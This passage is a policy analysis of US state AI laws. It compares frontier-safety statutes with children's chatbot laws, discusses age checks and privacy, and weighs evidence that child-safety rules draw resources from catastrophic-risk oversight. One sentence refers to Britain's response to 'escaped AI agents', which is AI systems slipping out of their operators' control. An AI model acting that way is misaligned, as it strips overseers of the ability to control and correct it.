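The three frontier laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and their definitions of catastrophic risk are almost identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws have effectively created a national standard. Illinois adds the audit, and the reporting deadlines vary, but a developer can handle the deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to work out how to combine the new duties with their existing compliance programmes.

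The chatbot laws have no such common core. A developer that wants one version for teenagers nationwide may have to build it around the strictest wording. New York's ban on chatbots presenting anything as their personal opinion could then affect how a model talks to a student in Ohio, even though Ohio's legislators never voted for it.

Brundage prefers a federal framework that includes risks to children. It would fix this problem, but it might weaken protections if Congress replaced the state laws with a milder law. A more modest solution would be for states to copy one another's definitions, as they did for frontier AI.

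### Privacy costs without a frontier benefit

The ITIF supports some child safety rules, including crisis protocols, better parental controls and an optional device setting that tells apps the user is a child. It opposes age checks for all users, partly because adults would have to give up personal information so that companies could identify minors. California's age signal partly addresses this objection.

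The loss of privacy might be easier to justify if age checks also helped developers keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers, but there is no public evidence that they do.

Age checks could make frontier safety harder. Leicht points out that Britain's checks caused a backlash, which opened a once-popular child protection effort to many kinds of criticism. If people come to resent every request for identification, a developer may face more resistance when it tries to verify who is using a model for virology or cybersecurity. Claude's users objected when Anthropic expanded its checks in 2026, but this does not show that age laws were the cause.

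### Evidence of displacement

If child safety were taking attention and resources from frontier risks, the effect should appear in several places.

| Where to look | What is known | What would show displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026, according to the ITIF | Frontier bills that legislators dropped to make time for chatbot bills |
| Laws passed | At least fourteen companion chatbot statutes in twelve states; three frontier laws in three states | States that abandoned a frontier law after passing a chatbot law |
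| Regulators | New York charges large developers for the cost of its frontier office | Staff or money moving from frontier oversight to child safety |
| Lobbying | Encode worked on both SB 53 and Adam's Law | Less effort on frontier bills by groups that took up child safety |
| Company safety teams | No public breakdown between child safety and catastrophic risk | Staff or computing power moving from one to the other |

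The number of bills shows what legislators are paying attention to, but not what they would have done otherwise. A frontier developer usually releases the same model nationwide, so a few state laws can affect its conduct everywhere. A fourth frontier law would add much less than the first did, which may be one reason there are so few.

State laws provide some evidence against displacement. California and New York have each passed two chatbot laws and a frontier law, and Newsom signed California's frontier law, SB 53, within two weeks of signing SB 243, a chatbot law. Illinois, which has the strictest frontier law, is not among the twelve states with companion chatbot laws. That could mean its legislators had more time for frontier risks, but one state is weak evidence. Among the other ten states with chatbot laws, Connecticut protected frontier whistleblowers in the same bill. Idaho and Hawaii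 probably would not have passed a frontier law even if nobody had proposed a chatbot law.

The imbalance is sharpest in Britain, where the government responded differently to nude images of children than to escaped AI agents. However, Britain's general policy of regulating AI where people use it could have produced this imbalance without any campaign for children's safety.

Advocacy groups did not divide neatly between child safety and frontier AI risks. The Children's Advocacy Institute opposed an early version of the bill that became Adam's Law, according to the California Legislature. Encode worked on both that bill and SB 53, which suggests that one organisation can pursue both aims. This does not show how much more Encode might have achieved on frontier risks by working only on those.

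Future enforcement may favour child safety. Under Adam's Law, a local prosecutor's office keeps the penalties it wins, while only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. Local prosecutors therefore have a financial reason to bring cases about chatbots and children but cannot bring cases about catastrophic risks. This remains a prediction, because most of the duties in Adam's Law have not yet taken effect. New York has reduced the risk to its own frontier office by making developers pay for it, so the office does not have to compete with child safety programmes for funding.

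Displacement inside the companies would matter most and is the hardest to see. Complying with fourteen chatbot statutes takes lawyers, engineers and testers. A company can hire more of them, but people who understand how to make models safe are scarce, and some could move from catastrophic risks to whichever rules carry the largest penalties. Audits may eventually provide some evidence, because both Illinois and California require auditors to examine which senior staff are responsible for compliance and how much authority they have. From 2029, California's attorney general could compare the two sets of findings for a company such as OpenAI. The public will see a redacted report from Illinois and only a short summary from California.
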